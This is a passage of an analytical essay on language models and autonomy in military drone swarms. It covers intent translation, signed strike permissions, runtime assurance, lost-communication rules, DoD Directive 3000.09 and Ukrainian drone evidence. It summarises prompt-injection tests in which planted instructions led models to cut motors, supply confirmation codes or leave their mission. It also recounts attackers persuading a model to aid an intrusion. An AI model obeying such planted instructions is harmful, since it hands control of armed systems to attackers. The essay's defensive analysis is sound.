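Some designs confine the language model to a narrower job. *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, by Ji, Hu and colleagues, describes software that retrieves background knowledge and the most similar worked example before it writes any code. It then analyses the intent, identifies tactics, splits the job into small tasks, assigns each drone a role and orders the tasks. This design succeeded 94% of the time, about as well as expert manual control, while using a language model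 directly succeeded 11% of the time. *Human informed adaptive swarm mission planning* uses the model only to turn a supervisor's guidance into constraints. A conventional solver then revises the plan for some of the robots, which in simulation improved safety and the share of deadlines met. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) has the model write code that assigns routes to several reconnaissance drones, and adds an onboard verifier.

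*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses models small enough for modest hardware to turn spoken or typed orders into behaviour trees. Ordinary software then rejects any tree that has a faulty structure or contains an action outside an approved list. Typical failures included explanatory text in place of a tree, missing parts and invented actions. Before further training, and with no examples in the prompt, the best model produced a valid tree in none of 50 tests. After training on 2,063 artificial examples, it produced one in 72% of tests, or 98% when the prompt also contained two worked examples. These figures measure whether a tree is valid, not whether it does what the user wanted. Majeed and Majid also acknowledge that their system, unlike controllers that use temporal logic, does not prove that the swarm will behave safely as it runs.

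These results favour using a language model to translate the commander's intent before take-off and conventional software to fly the mission. In Ramos Silva and Burke's harness, the model ran on the ground or in its provider's cloud, so the aircraft could not reach it during jamming. Translating beforehand also leaves time to check the result.

### SYNTHComm

Annett and Giordano would build the commander's intent more deeply into the software. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because by then algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Their proposed model, SYNTHComm, would base each automated decision partly on preferences that people set in advance.

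The mathematics resembles an audio equaliser, which separates slow vibrations (bass) from fast ones (treble) and turns each up or down. SYNTHComm describes an AI agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), where *f* is frequency. The low frequencies hold things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. The high frequencies hold quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission's priorities and acceptable risk. In its simplest form, the result is:

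S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

S(*f*) is the behaviour people would observe. The function preserves the slow components and amplifies or reduces the fast ones to suit the context.

As an invented example, suppose the search plan pulls an aircraft towards the next wood with a strength of 1, while a moving vehicle pulls it away with a strength of 3. If W is 0.9 for slow components and 0.2 for fast ones, the weighted pulls are 0.9 for the plan and 0.6 for the vehicle, so the aircraft follows the plan. If the vehicle's pull rises to 5, its weighted pull becomes 1.0 and the aircraft follows the vehicle. The weighting therefore favours the intent but doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will follow it, so a boundary that no aircraft may cross would still need a separate rule.

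The proposal does not explain how to measure the frequency of a single decision, such as whether to follow a vehicle, or who may change W when the link is down. The text describes S(*f*) as the system's realised behaviour, but the figure caption calls it "supervisory constraints". The caption also says that influence shifts from supervisors to the machine as conditions become more dynamic, which is when a commander would most want her intent to prevail. Annett and Giordano are still developing the fuzzy logic (logic that allows degrees between true and false) that would represent shared control, and they report no test of the model.

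Protecting slow-changing information has a deeper problem. It would protect an outdated map but not the news that refugees have just entered the search area, which should override almost everything. The useful core of SYNTHComm is its requirement that people state their priorities before the software starts narrowing the options. A commander can do this with ordinary constraints and weights.

### A literal reading, and a read-back that catches it

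The first draft for the search mission contains a serious mistake. Each aircraft has to search about 16.7 square kilometres. If it flies at 20 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 250 metres wide, it searches 0.3 square kilometres a minute and needs about 56 minutes, which leaves roughly four minutes to spare.

Now suppose jamming starts at minute 10 and an aircraft finds a launcher at minute 15. To report it, the aircraft would have to fly five minutes towards the operators to regain the link, then five minutes back. This detour would leave a tenth of its sector unsearched at the end of the hour. But the staff made "search the whole area" a hard constraint, so the software rules out the detour, stores the sighting and continues searching.

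If the jamming ends at minute 45, the report arrives half an hour late. By then the launcher has gone, and the artillery fires on an empty field or on a lorry that has since parked there. The aircraft has searched its whole sector, reported the launcher and headed home, as the second and third sentences of the order required. The first sentence had no effect on what the aircraft did, because the staff had stored it as a note.

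A read-back can catch this before take-off. The software outputs a description of what it will do, and the commander corrects it, much as she would after a subordinate's backbrief. The read-back should describe the plan the aircraft will execute, not just restate the order. One method is to run the loaded plan in a simulator and describe the results.

In this case the commander would learn from the read-back that an aircraft that finds a launcher during jamming stores the sighting and keeps searching, and that in a rehearsal with jamming from minute 10 to minute 45, the oldest report arrived 34 minutes late. She had not thought about the age of reports when she wrote her order, but she would see at once that 34 minutes is too long. She would reply that launchers often move within ten minutes and that she would accept gaps in the search to hear about them sooner.

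The staff then turn "search the whole area" from a constraint into a preference. A plan earns one point for each percent of the sector searched and loses points for each minute a report is late. The staff also tell the software to assume that any jamming will last another 30 minutes. Which plan scores highest depends on how many points they deduct for each minute of delay.

| Choice | Sector searched | Delay | Score at 2 points per minute | Score at 0.2 points per minute |
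|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on searching | 100% | 30 minutes | 40 | 94 |
| Fly back to report | 90% | 5 minutes | 80 | 89 |

Few commanders could say whether the right weight is 2 or 0.2, but the staff can ask a commander whether she would give up a tenth of a sector to get a sighting 25 minutes sooner. If she says yes, the weight has to be more than 0.4.

The corrected plan also needs a read-back. A second rehearsal might show the recognition software mislabelling several lorries as launchers, and aircraft spending much of the hour flying back to report them. The commander could then limit each aircraft to one reporting trip, and only for a label with at least 90% confidence. She would need to test those limits too, but she would now understand the choice she was making.

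A person has to receive the read-back. Ramos Silva and Burke had their software answer dangerous commands with an "are you sure?" message and a one-time code, but it sent both to the language model. When they planted an instruction to cut the motors, models that followed it returned the code themselves. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, a program that turns a typed order into a plan for ground vehicles and aircraft and submits it for approval before anything moves. Fury then adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so whoever approves the plan also needs to know how far Fury can change it.

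Software could also check the order itself. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that checks a commander's draft intent for logic and against the orders from her own headquarters. Such an assistant might have flagged that the order didn't say how old a sighting could be before it was useless. A rehearsal, by contrast, reveals only the cases that the staff think to run, and a commander who receives two hundred of them will skim. The staff should list first the cases in which the plan sacrifices something she asked for, because she may have time to read only one page before take-off.

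## Enforcing limits on the device

When the commander approves the read-back, she knows what the loaded plan will do in the cases her staff rehearsed. In the air, the software may still propose a different action because of a fault, a misleading sensor reading or a situation that nobody rehearsed. Engineers can hold an aircraft to her limits with an authority check, which is separate from the AI model and blocks any action that lacks a valid permission. The check matters most for attacks, so in this section the twelve search aircraft are armed again, with two missiles each.

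### Limits and signed permissions

A permission to attack needs at least four limits. The table gives an example of each for one aircraft, what the aircraft compares it with, and how that comparison can go wrong.

| Limit | Entry in the permission | Compared with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Northern half, as corner coordinates | The estimated point where the missile will land | Jamming or false satellite signals shift the estimate |
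| Time | Minute 25 to minute 45 | A clock on board | The clock accepts a false time signal |
| Target type | Mobile missile launcher, at least 95% confidence | The recognition software's label and score | A lorry or decoy looks like a launcher |
| Number of engagements | One attack by this aircraft | A counter in protected memory | A restart resets the counter |

The commander's staff sign the permission with a secret cryptographic key. The aircraft can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the permission and that nobody has altered it, but not to create a new one. It can make this check without a network. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an AI agent, needs only the public key and a session identifier to verify an authorisation. A signed permission can therefore travel by any route. One aircraft could pass a renewal to another that a hill has cut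 off, and the receiving aircraft would detect any change made on the way.

*AGENTCAP* (2026), a similar scheme for software agents, gives each permission an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. An agent may pass its permission on, but the new permission must cover the same action, with no more uses and no later expiry. Staff who divide three attacks among several aircraft must also make sure that the shares add up to three, because disconnected aircraft cannot keep a shared count of the attacks they have made.

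The *AGENTCAP* check also looks for revoked permissions, but a jammed aircraft cannot receive news of a revocation. Until the link returns, only the expiry time limits how long a mistaken permission stays in force. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent renewals cause fatigue and infrequent ones leave outdated authority in place. If every aircraft needed a new permission every five minutes, the two operators would handle 144 renewals in the hour and would probably soon stop reading them.

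### The check, step by step

A workable check runs in this order:

1. The AI model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as an attack on the vehicle at certain coordinates. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the check rejects the proposal and does not guess.
2. The check looks for a permission with a valid signature that names this aircraft and this action and has an attack left.
3. It compares position and time with the limits, allowing for error. If the position estimate could be wrong by 800 metres, the missile must land at least 800 metres inside the boundary.
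4. It compares the target label and confidence score with the permission, and confirms that the images are recent enough.
5. It selects one of four outcomes: act, ask a human, hold or abort.

The aircraft acts only if every condition is met, so a very high confidence score cannot make up for a position outside the boundary. When a case is doubtful, the aircraft asks a human, or holds if the link is down. While holding, it keeps following the vehicle without firing and runs the check again if something changes. If it aborts, for example because a bus has pulled up beside the target, it ends the attack and goes back to searching.

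The check must also handle facts it cannot establish, such as the device's position after the satellite signal is lost. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes halting as a third result, alongside permitting and refusing, and requires the software to confirm its authority at the moment it acts instead of relying on an earlier approval.

Timing can invalidate an attack even when the target is real. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of road vehicles, distinguishes evidence that is too old from a decision that comes too late. An aircraft attacking a launcher might rely on a picture taken before the launcher drove into a village, or finish its check after the launcher has disappeared into a wood. In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi attach a lifetime to every sensor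 reading. In their coastal surveillance example, a camera confirms a suspected drone after the radar reading has expired, so the software cannot combine the two and no interception follows.

### The West Point argument

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that a commander's authority should be "an enforceable condition on action" built into the machine. He describes three gaps between the authority a commander holds and what a machine does:

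- The machine acts faster than people can review. A supervisor with a veto may have to answer for an attack that was over before she saw it.
- Steps that each look harmless add up to harm, and a check on single actions misses the pattern.
- An enemy can talk a model out of its restraint. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, the attackers persuaded a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations.

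Oktenli offers three remedies. Designers should enforce permissions outside the model, preferably with hardware the model does not control, so that a misleading message cannot change the result. The system should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. The need for human approval should depend on the stakes. A machine may move or collect sensor data by itself, but a person must authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm.

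Enforcing limits outside the model and pausing it are good ways to deal with persuasion and speed, respectively. Requiring more approval for higher-stakes actions works less well when steps that seem harmless on their own lead to an attack. Suppose one aircraft passes on a doubtful label, a second moves closer because of it, and a third cites both when it proposes an attack. An operator would have to approve the attack, but might see only the last step. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) addresses this problem more directly, with a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has drifted from what is acceptable. A limit on the number of attacks is a crude version of the same idea.

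The essay reports no tests, and its author, Oktenli, has a stake in the subject. His research proposal to the US defence agency DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, lists four provisional patents. Like Wei and Shu, he leaves open whether a permission signed twenty minutes earlier counts as human approval.

### The ethical governor

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first working example of ethical machine reasoning, an "ethical governor" from 2009. It was a separate component that kept the rest of the system within limits, like the governor on a steam engine. When a robot's software proposed an attack, the governor checked it against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The attack could proceed only if it broke no prohibition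 and at least one obligation applied, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The governor then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians.

In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital and an apartment building. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi. It permitted the attack because Arkin's team had given it a table of hypothetical values for how much civilian harm was acceptable at each level of military importance.

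People had made most of the moral judgments before the simulated flight, when they wrote that table. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. The governor also depended on correct identification, which Arkin's team assumed would eventually be possible. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objected that even people find it very hard to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

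### Runtime assurance

Control engineers developed a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, for machines that are too complex to verify. A simple, verified controller overrides a complex, unverified one. *GURU* (2026) traces the method to Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001, which engineers later adapted for flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a modern version with a high-performance controller that uses machine learning, a monitor, a verified safe controller, and a way of switching between the controllers.

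On a search aircraft, an AI model could choose the route while a monitor repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft still has room to turn before it reaches the boundary. When the aircraft has almost run out of room, the safe controller takes over and makes the turn. The AI model can be as complicated as its designers like, because staying inside the boundary depends on the monitor and the turn. Overriding an attack is simpler than overriding a flight path, because the aircraft only has to hold its fire.

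A modified F-16 provided a demanding test of the method. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 in which software limited the aircraft's position, altitude and g-forces. It blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

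The software calculates λ as *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>, where *h* is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup turn now, and β sets how sharply the software takes over. If β is 1, a margin of 2 gives a λ of about 0.14, so the pilot has most of the control. At a margin of 0.1, λ is about 0.9 and the backup has most of the control, and at a margin of zero it has all of it.

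The software passed all 14 test points, even though the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed behind its geofence (a boundary set in software) and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded differently from the simplified ones in the software's model. That model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and the mathematical guarantee applies only as far as the model is accurate. The tests showed that software can override a determined pilot, but no AI model was at the controls. Blending also has no equivalent for weapons, because a missile launch can't be partly carried out the way a turn can.

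### Tests with language models

Ramos Silva and Burke tested whether a geofence would keep a drone controlled by a language model inside its permitted zone. In 110 simulated trials, they told a model to fly the drone to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the zone. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, the models issued the command, and the server that relayed their commands blocked it every time. With an older server that had no geofence, the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. The new server's checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each request, too small a delay to justify leaving them out.

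Models under a planted instruction got past the "are you sure?" message, so Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a person should confirm dangerous commands by a route to which the model has no access, for example by pressing a button. Both results support enforcing limits outside the model. But their geofence check ran on a ground computer, where it could not stop software on board a jammed aircraft. The search aircraft need the check on board, between the AI model and the missile release.

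In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested an authorisation gate for robots that compares every proposed action with a signed mission naming the robot, objects, regions, limits and expiry time. Text that a camera reads on a sign can inform the robot's plan but cannot change the mission. In 240 trials, planted instructions led two language models to depart from the signed mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The trials covered only plans, without a robot or a full simulator. The gate also relies on a clock and a position estimate. The attackers in the trials could not tamper with either, but an enemy with a jammer can attack the position estimate.

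Hardware can enforce the simplest limits even if all the software fails. Borghoff and colleagues propose analogue circuits between each vehicle's flight controller and its motors, any of which can reduce or block an unsafe command. Such a circuit can detect excessive tilt or thrust, but not whether a target is a launcher. One of their example circuits lands or stops a vehicle that loses a radio tone, so a jammer could ground the whole swarm. Their rule for higher-level software is more useful in a war. Vehicles that lose contact revert to safe local behaviour until they receive new mission instructions, so jamming can reduce their authority but not expand it.

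### Where the check falls short

An authority check can compare coordinates and times with fixed numbers, but it has no such number for whether someone is a civilian. The label "launcher", the confidence score and the count of people nearby all come from the same cameras and recognition software that proposed the attack, so if these outputs are wrong, the check will approve the mistake.

Even a small error rate can produce many false labels. Suppose ten launchers and 900 lorries pass the cameras during the hour. If the software recognises nine of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the lorries as launchers, it produces eighteen "launcher" labels, half of them wrong. The signature, the boundary and the clock would not separate the nine lorries from the nine launchers. A higher confidence threshold helps only if the software is less confident when it is wrong, and an enemy builds decoys to make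 it confident in wrong labels. Borghoff and colleagues propose blocking a mission when two sensors disagree, which is useful if the sensors make different mistakes.

Twelve aircraft do not provide twelve independent safeguards, because a fault in their shared software can affect them all. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where such shared faults are the main worry. The usual defence is to use different designs. Aircraft that each pass their own checks can also do harm together. For instance, two might fire at the same launcher and double the danger to people nearby. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes assuring the interactions between independent controllers as substantially harder than assuring the decisions of one.

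Defaulting to inaction also has a military drawback. Wei and Shu accept that a system that stops whenever its AI model is unavailable, restricted or uncertified may be safer than one that carries on, but they call it "strategically brittle" if the force has no workable replacement. A delegated permission reduces the enemy's incentive to jam the aircraft, because the enemy still has to hide the launchers until the permission expires. A longer permission forces the enemy to hide them for longer but lets the aircraft fire on older information. The commander has to choose between those risks when she sets the expiry time and decides what the aircraft should do if the link fails.

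### The permission at minutes 40 and 46

In the search mission, the commander's first strike permission runs out at minute 20, and every aircraft holds its fire. At minute 25 she sees little traffic on the roads and renews the permission for twenty minutes. Her staff send the renewal to the six aircraft searching the northern half, allowing each one attack, and the link fails a minute later. She has accepted up to six attacks that may be impossible to stop. The renewal assumes that the weapon has passed the required reviews and that a signed permission counts as human approval.

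| Aircraft | Situation | At minute 40 | At minute 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Have the renewal, an unused attack and a good position fix | May attack a launcher that passes every check | Hold, because the permission has expired |
| 4 | Has the renewal, but its position could be wrong by 800 metres and its target is 500 metres from the boundary | Holds unless it gets a better fix | Holds |
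| 5 | Attacked a launcher at minute 32 | Holds, despite having a missile left | Holds |
| 6 | Was behind a ridge and missed the renewal | Holds unless another aircraft relays it | Holds |
| 7 to 12 | Are searching the south without a permission | Hold | Hold |

All twelve aircraft keep searching and storing their sightings at both times. The missile has to land before the permission expires at minute 45. If the missile flies for 40 seconds, the aircraft must release it by 44 minutes 20 seconds. If the check also requires a 30-second pause, the software must propose the attack by 43 minutes 50 seconds.

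Suppose that at minute 36 the commander learns that buses full of civilians have entered the northern half. She cannot cancel the permission, so for nine more minutes aircraft 1, 2 and 3 could fire near the buses if their software fails to recognise them. At minute 46, aircraft 2 finds a real launcher on an empty road but cannot attack it because the permission has expired. A ten-minute permission would have expired at minute 35, before the buses arrived, but it would also have prevented an attack on any launcher found at minute 40.

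## Planning for lost communications

The renewed permission determines whether an aircraft may fire at minute 40. The staff also have to decide where it flies while out of contact, how it shares work with the other aircraft, and what happens if the commander changes her mind. These settings make up its link-loss behaviour.

The aircraft first has to detect that the link has failed. Usually the ground station sends a short signal, or heartbeat, every second or so, and the aircraft treats the link as lost after a set period of silence. With a two-second limit, the aircraft will change its behaviour every time a building briefly blocks the signal, while with a five-minute limit, an armed aircraft may continue to operate as if its operators could still veto an attack. Designers can set a separate limit for each function, such as two seconds for attacks and thirty for changes of course. The heartbeat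 should also confirm that the station is receiving the aircraft's own signal. Otherwise, if only that signal fails, the aircraft will carry on as if supervised while its operators look at a frozen picture.

### Five link-loss behaviours

| Behaviour | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the aircraft and brings its sightings home | The enemy can clear the area with a jammer, and may follow the aircraft to its operators |
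| Wait | Costs little if the interruption is short | Uses up the battery, and a circling aircraft is easy to shoot down |
| Continue without force | The search goes on, and a wrong label kills nobody for now | Launchers may escape |
| Engage only targets a human has already chosen | A person has judged that particular target | The situation around the target may have changed since |
| Keep selecting targets within limits | Jamming does not protect the launchers | Nobody checks the label before the missile lands |

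Returning home requires a reliable position fix, though it looks like the safest option and many civilian drones do it by default. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made it fall back on its autopilot, and then sent it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, an aircraft that flies home by satellite navigation alone is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

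A waiting aircraft might climb to regain contact, but height also gives a jammer a clearer path to it. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on interviews in Ukraine, reports that Russia's most powerful jammers effectively block satellite communications above two kilometres.

A force can combine these behaviours, for example by having an aircraft wait for one minute, search for twenty minutes without attacking, and then return home. The hardest choice is between the behaviours in the last two rows of the table. In both, the aircraft may kill people while nobody can stop it, but a person has looked at the target only in the fourth row.

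### The wording in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The directive therefore allowed the fourth behaviour for these weapons but prohibited the fifth.

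The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits that sentence, so only the 2012 version explicitly bars weapons from picking new targets after losing contact. The practical change is smaller than it looks, because a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails still counts as autonomous and normally needs senior approval. Officials could also give that approval under the 2012 version, so neither version bans the fifth behaviour outright. But designers and testers no longer have a plain requirement that they could check with a jammer.

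The newer text is also stricter about a weapon that cannot finish an engagement as intended. The weapon must now end the engagement or "obtain" more input from an operator, whereas the 2012 version let it end the engagement or "seek" input. A jammed aircraft could have met the 2012 requirement by sending a request that nobody received.

The 2023 version also defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes any general class or type of target. Operators who name "launchers in this area" have therefore not selected a specific target group. An aircraft that is allowed to attack whichever launchers it finds during jamming is using the fifth behaviour, even if a signed permission limits where and when it can attack.

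### Evidence from Ukraine and Russia

Nearly all the field evidence concerns the fourth behaviour. In Ukraine, pilots typically steer small explosive drones, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, by watching video from the drone. Jamming often cuts the link during the approach. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the target in the video and steers the last stretch by itself.

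*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 29 November 2025) describes one such attack. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade, who uses the name Mex, had recently hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have hit it without the guidance. Ukraine had deployed dozens of such systems, some of them on thousands of drones, and Russia used the technology too. Ukraine's stated policy required a human to make every decision to strike.

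The reported hit rates come from people with different interests and different access to the facts. In July 2024, before terminal guidance became common, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, a unit would need nearly seven drones per hit without the software and one or two with it. That is a fivefold improvement, but it would be only about twofold starting from the official's figure for most units.

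Manufacturers' figures also depend on the choice of baseline. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $50 and says drones equipped with it succeed up to four times as often as drones that a pilot steers all the way. The fourfold figure may come from a comparison with inexperienced pilots under heavy jamming.

The Hornet is a larger Ukrainian attack drone with fixed wings. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%. Russian analysts have no reason to advertise the drone, but the figure may be too high, because they may exaggerate a threat to their own troops and are more likely to learn of drones that arrive than of those that crash on the way.

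Independent evidence that drones can stay locked on a target after losing their signal is stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that the Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which kept its lock on the target after losing the signal. One video shows that the method can work but not how often. Kostiuk and colleagues found that frontline AI mostly performs narrow tasks such as terminal guidance and target tracking, while humans still make the lethal decisions. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often needed improvement and that its performance varied with battlefield conditions.

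The technology has since spread to longer-range drones. The journalist David Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that large-scale use began on short-range drones in 2025 and on "middle strike" drones, which attack supply convoys far behind the front, in 2026.

At longer ranges, it is less clear what the human has decided. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) explains that the software finds possible targets and an operator confirms which are real. The drone then needs no further contact. But Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front. This is the fourth behaviour if an operator confirms each truck, and the fifth if nobody does.

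Even with an ordinary lock, it can be unclear whether the operator or the software chose the target. Mex said that the software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the drone adjusts to the car. He may have meant that he marks the car itself from that distance, in which case the software only corrects his aim. But if he marks a spot on the road and the software finds a car near it, the software has helped choose the target.

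CSIS identifies Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on the device itself. But in the same paper, CSIS states both that nobody has fielded such autonomy and that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", and it gives no hit rate for the V2U. There is therefore much less evidence for letting a jammed weapon choose its own targets than for letting one finish an attack.

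None of these hit rates measures whether the target was the right one. If a drone locked onto a civilian van and hit it, the strike would count as a success.

### How quickly an order goes out of date

A drone that finishes an attack acts on a very recent human decision. According to StrategyPage, the Hornet cruises at 99 kilometres per hour, so it covers the last two kilometres in about 73 seconds. A permission on one of the search aircraft may be twenty minutes old when the aircraft uses it. If *T* is the average time between relevant changes on the ground, the chance that at least one has occurred by the time the information behind an order reaches age *t* is:

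P = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

Suppose a relevant fact changes on average once every two hours, so *T* is 120 minutes. The chance of a change in any one minute is then about 1 in 120. The order stays current for twenty minutes if the fact doesn't change in any of them, which happens about 85% of the time.

| Age | Chance that it is out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 1% | A Hornet covers its last two kilometres |
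| 11 minutes | 9% | The buses arrive at minute 36, after the renewal at minute 25 |
| 20 minutes | 15% | The renewal expires |
| 60 minutes | 39% | An order from take-off is still in force at the end of the mission |

The formula assumes that changes happen at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that nobody can tell the aircraft about them, and that a single change makes the order permanently out of date. The last assumption is a simplification, because a bus may drive away again.

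The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. An enemy who jams the link probably does so because something is about to happen, so changes are likely to cluster while the aircraft cannot receive updates. The information's age must also be measured from when someone collected it. If the commander's traffic report was already ten minutes old when she signed the renewal, it is thirty minutes old at expiry and the chance of a change rises to 22%.

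If an order depends on several independent facts, the rates at which they change add up. With five facts that each change once every two hours on average, there is a 57% chance that at least one has changed after twenty minutes. A commander can keep an order current for longer by making it depend on fewer facts. For example, an order to search a sector stays valid through most changes in traffic, unlike an order to attack any launcher there.

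She can also use the formula in reverse to choose an expiry time. To keep the chance of a change below 5%, the permission would have to end after about six minutes, and to keep it below 10%, after about twelve and a half. The chance of a wrong strike is lower, since most changes will not put a civilian beside a launcher at the moment the missile lands. The two-hour average is invented, and a real staff would have to estimate it from what they know of the area.

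### Recall and its failures

Commanders can withdraw an order that has gone out of date, but the withdrawal may not reach every unit. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. The next day U-853 torpedoed the *Black Point*, a coal ship, off Rhode Island and killed twelve men. American warships then sank the submarine with everyone aboard, so nobody knows whether its captain ignored the order or never received it.

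A commander who sends a recall and hears nothing back cannot tell whether the aircraft missed the order or obeyed it and its reply was lost. Extra confirmations do not solve this, because the last message can always go missing. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. So when the buses enter the northern half, the commander should assume that her recall has failed. She can still try to get someone to stop the buses, and she can keep her own patrols out of the area until the permission expires.

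The staff could reverse the default and let an aircraft attack only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Recall would then work even when no message arrived, but the enemy could stop every attack by jamming the signal. Expiring permissions are a compromise between the two defaults.

An enemy may also try to forge orders. Digital signatures make this very hard, but the enemy can record a genuine "hold" order and transmit it again an hour later. Each order therefore needs a serial number as well as a signature, so that the aircraft can reject any order it has already received. An enemy who captures an aircraft may obtain that aircraft's secret key, though not the commander's, and could use it to send the other aircraft false sightings.

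It makes sense to let more people stop an attack than start one. For example, the aircraft might accept a hold from the commander, her deputy or either operator, but accept permission to attack only from the commander. An enemy who steals an operator's key could then halt attacks but not start them.

Even genuine orders can conflict if the aircraft receive them at different times. Suppose the renewal is order 2 and a later hold is order 3. Aircraft 6 missed the renewal behind its ridge, and another aircraft then passes it the hold first and the renewal afterwards. The software must follow the most recently issued order, even if an older one arrives after it. The serial numbers let it reject order 2 because it already has order 3. When two aircraft meet, they should compare serial numbers and both keep the order with the higher number.

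### Submarines

Navies have dealt with unreliable submarine communications for a century. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and even the very low frequencies used for submarines penetrate only a few tens of metres. Shore stations repeat messages on a schedule, and submarines come up to listen, usually without replying so that they stay hidden. The captain sails with standing orders about where to go, what to attack and when to listen. Headquarters also assigns submarines separate areas of water, so that they do not attack each other and friendly ships know where submarines may be.

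Some standing orders cover the loss of the whole government. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the state. The letters stay in safes on board, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

Standing orders do not cover everything. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the submarine's officers later said they had never received the explanation. They had been out of contact, the boat was dangerously hot, and it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior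 officer travelling with them, helped calm him down. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

The search aircraft can copy several of these methods, including scheduled listening, separate areas and instructions for the loss of a commander. The comparison with submarines gives much less support to letting the aircraft choose targets, because a submarine out of contact still has a crew who can doubt an order, notice that the facts have changed and argue about what to do. Navies have relied on that crew whenever standing orders did not cover a situation.

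### Sharing work without a headquarters

Aircraft that lose contact with their operators may still be able to reach one another. In a mesh network, each device passes on messages for the others, so a message can get around a hill in several hops. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukrainian developers trying mesh networks, relay drones and satellite terminals to keep contact with ground robots. The enemy can easily detect the relay drones, and satellite terminals can lose their connection under trees.

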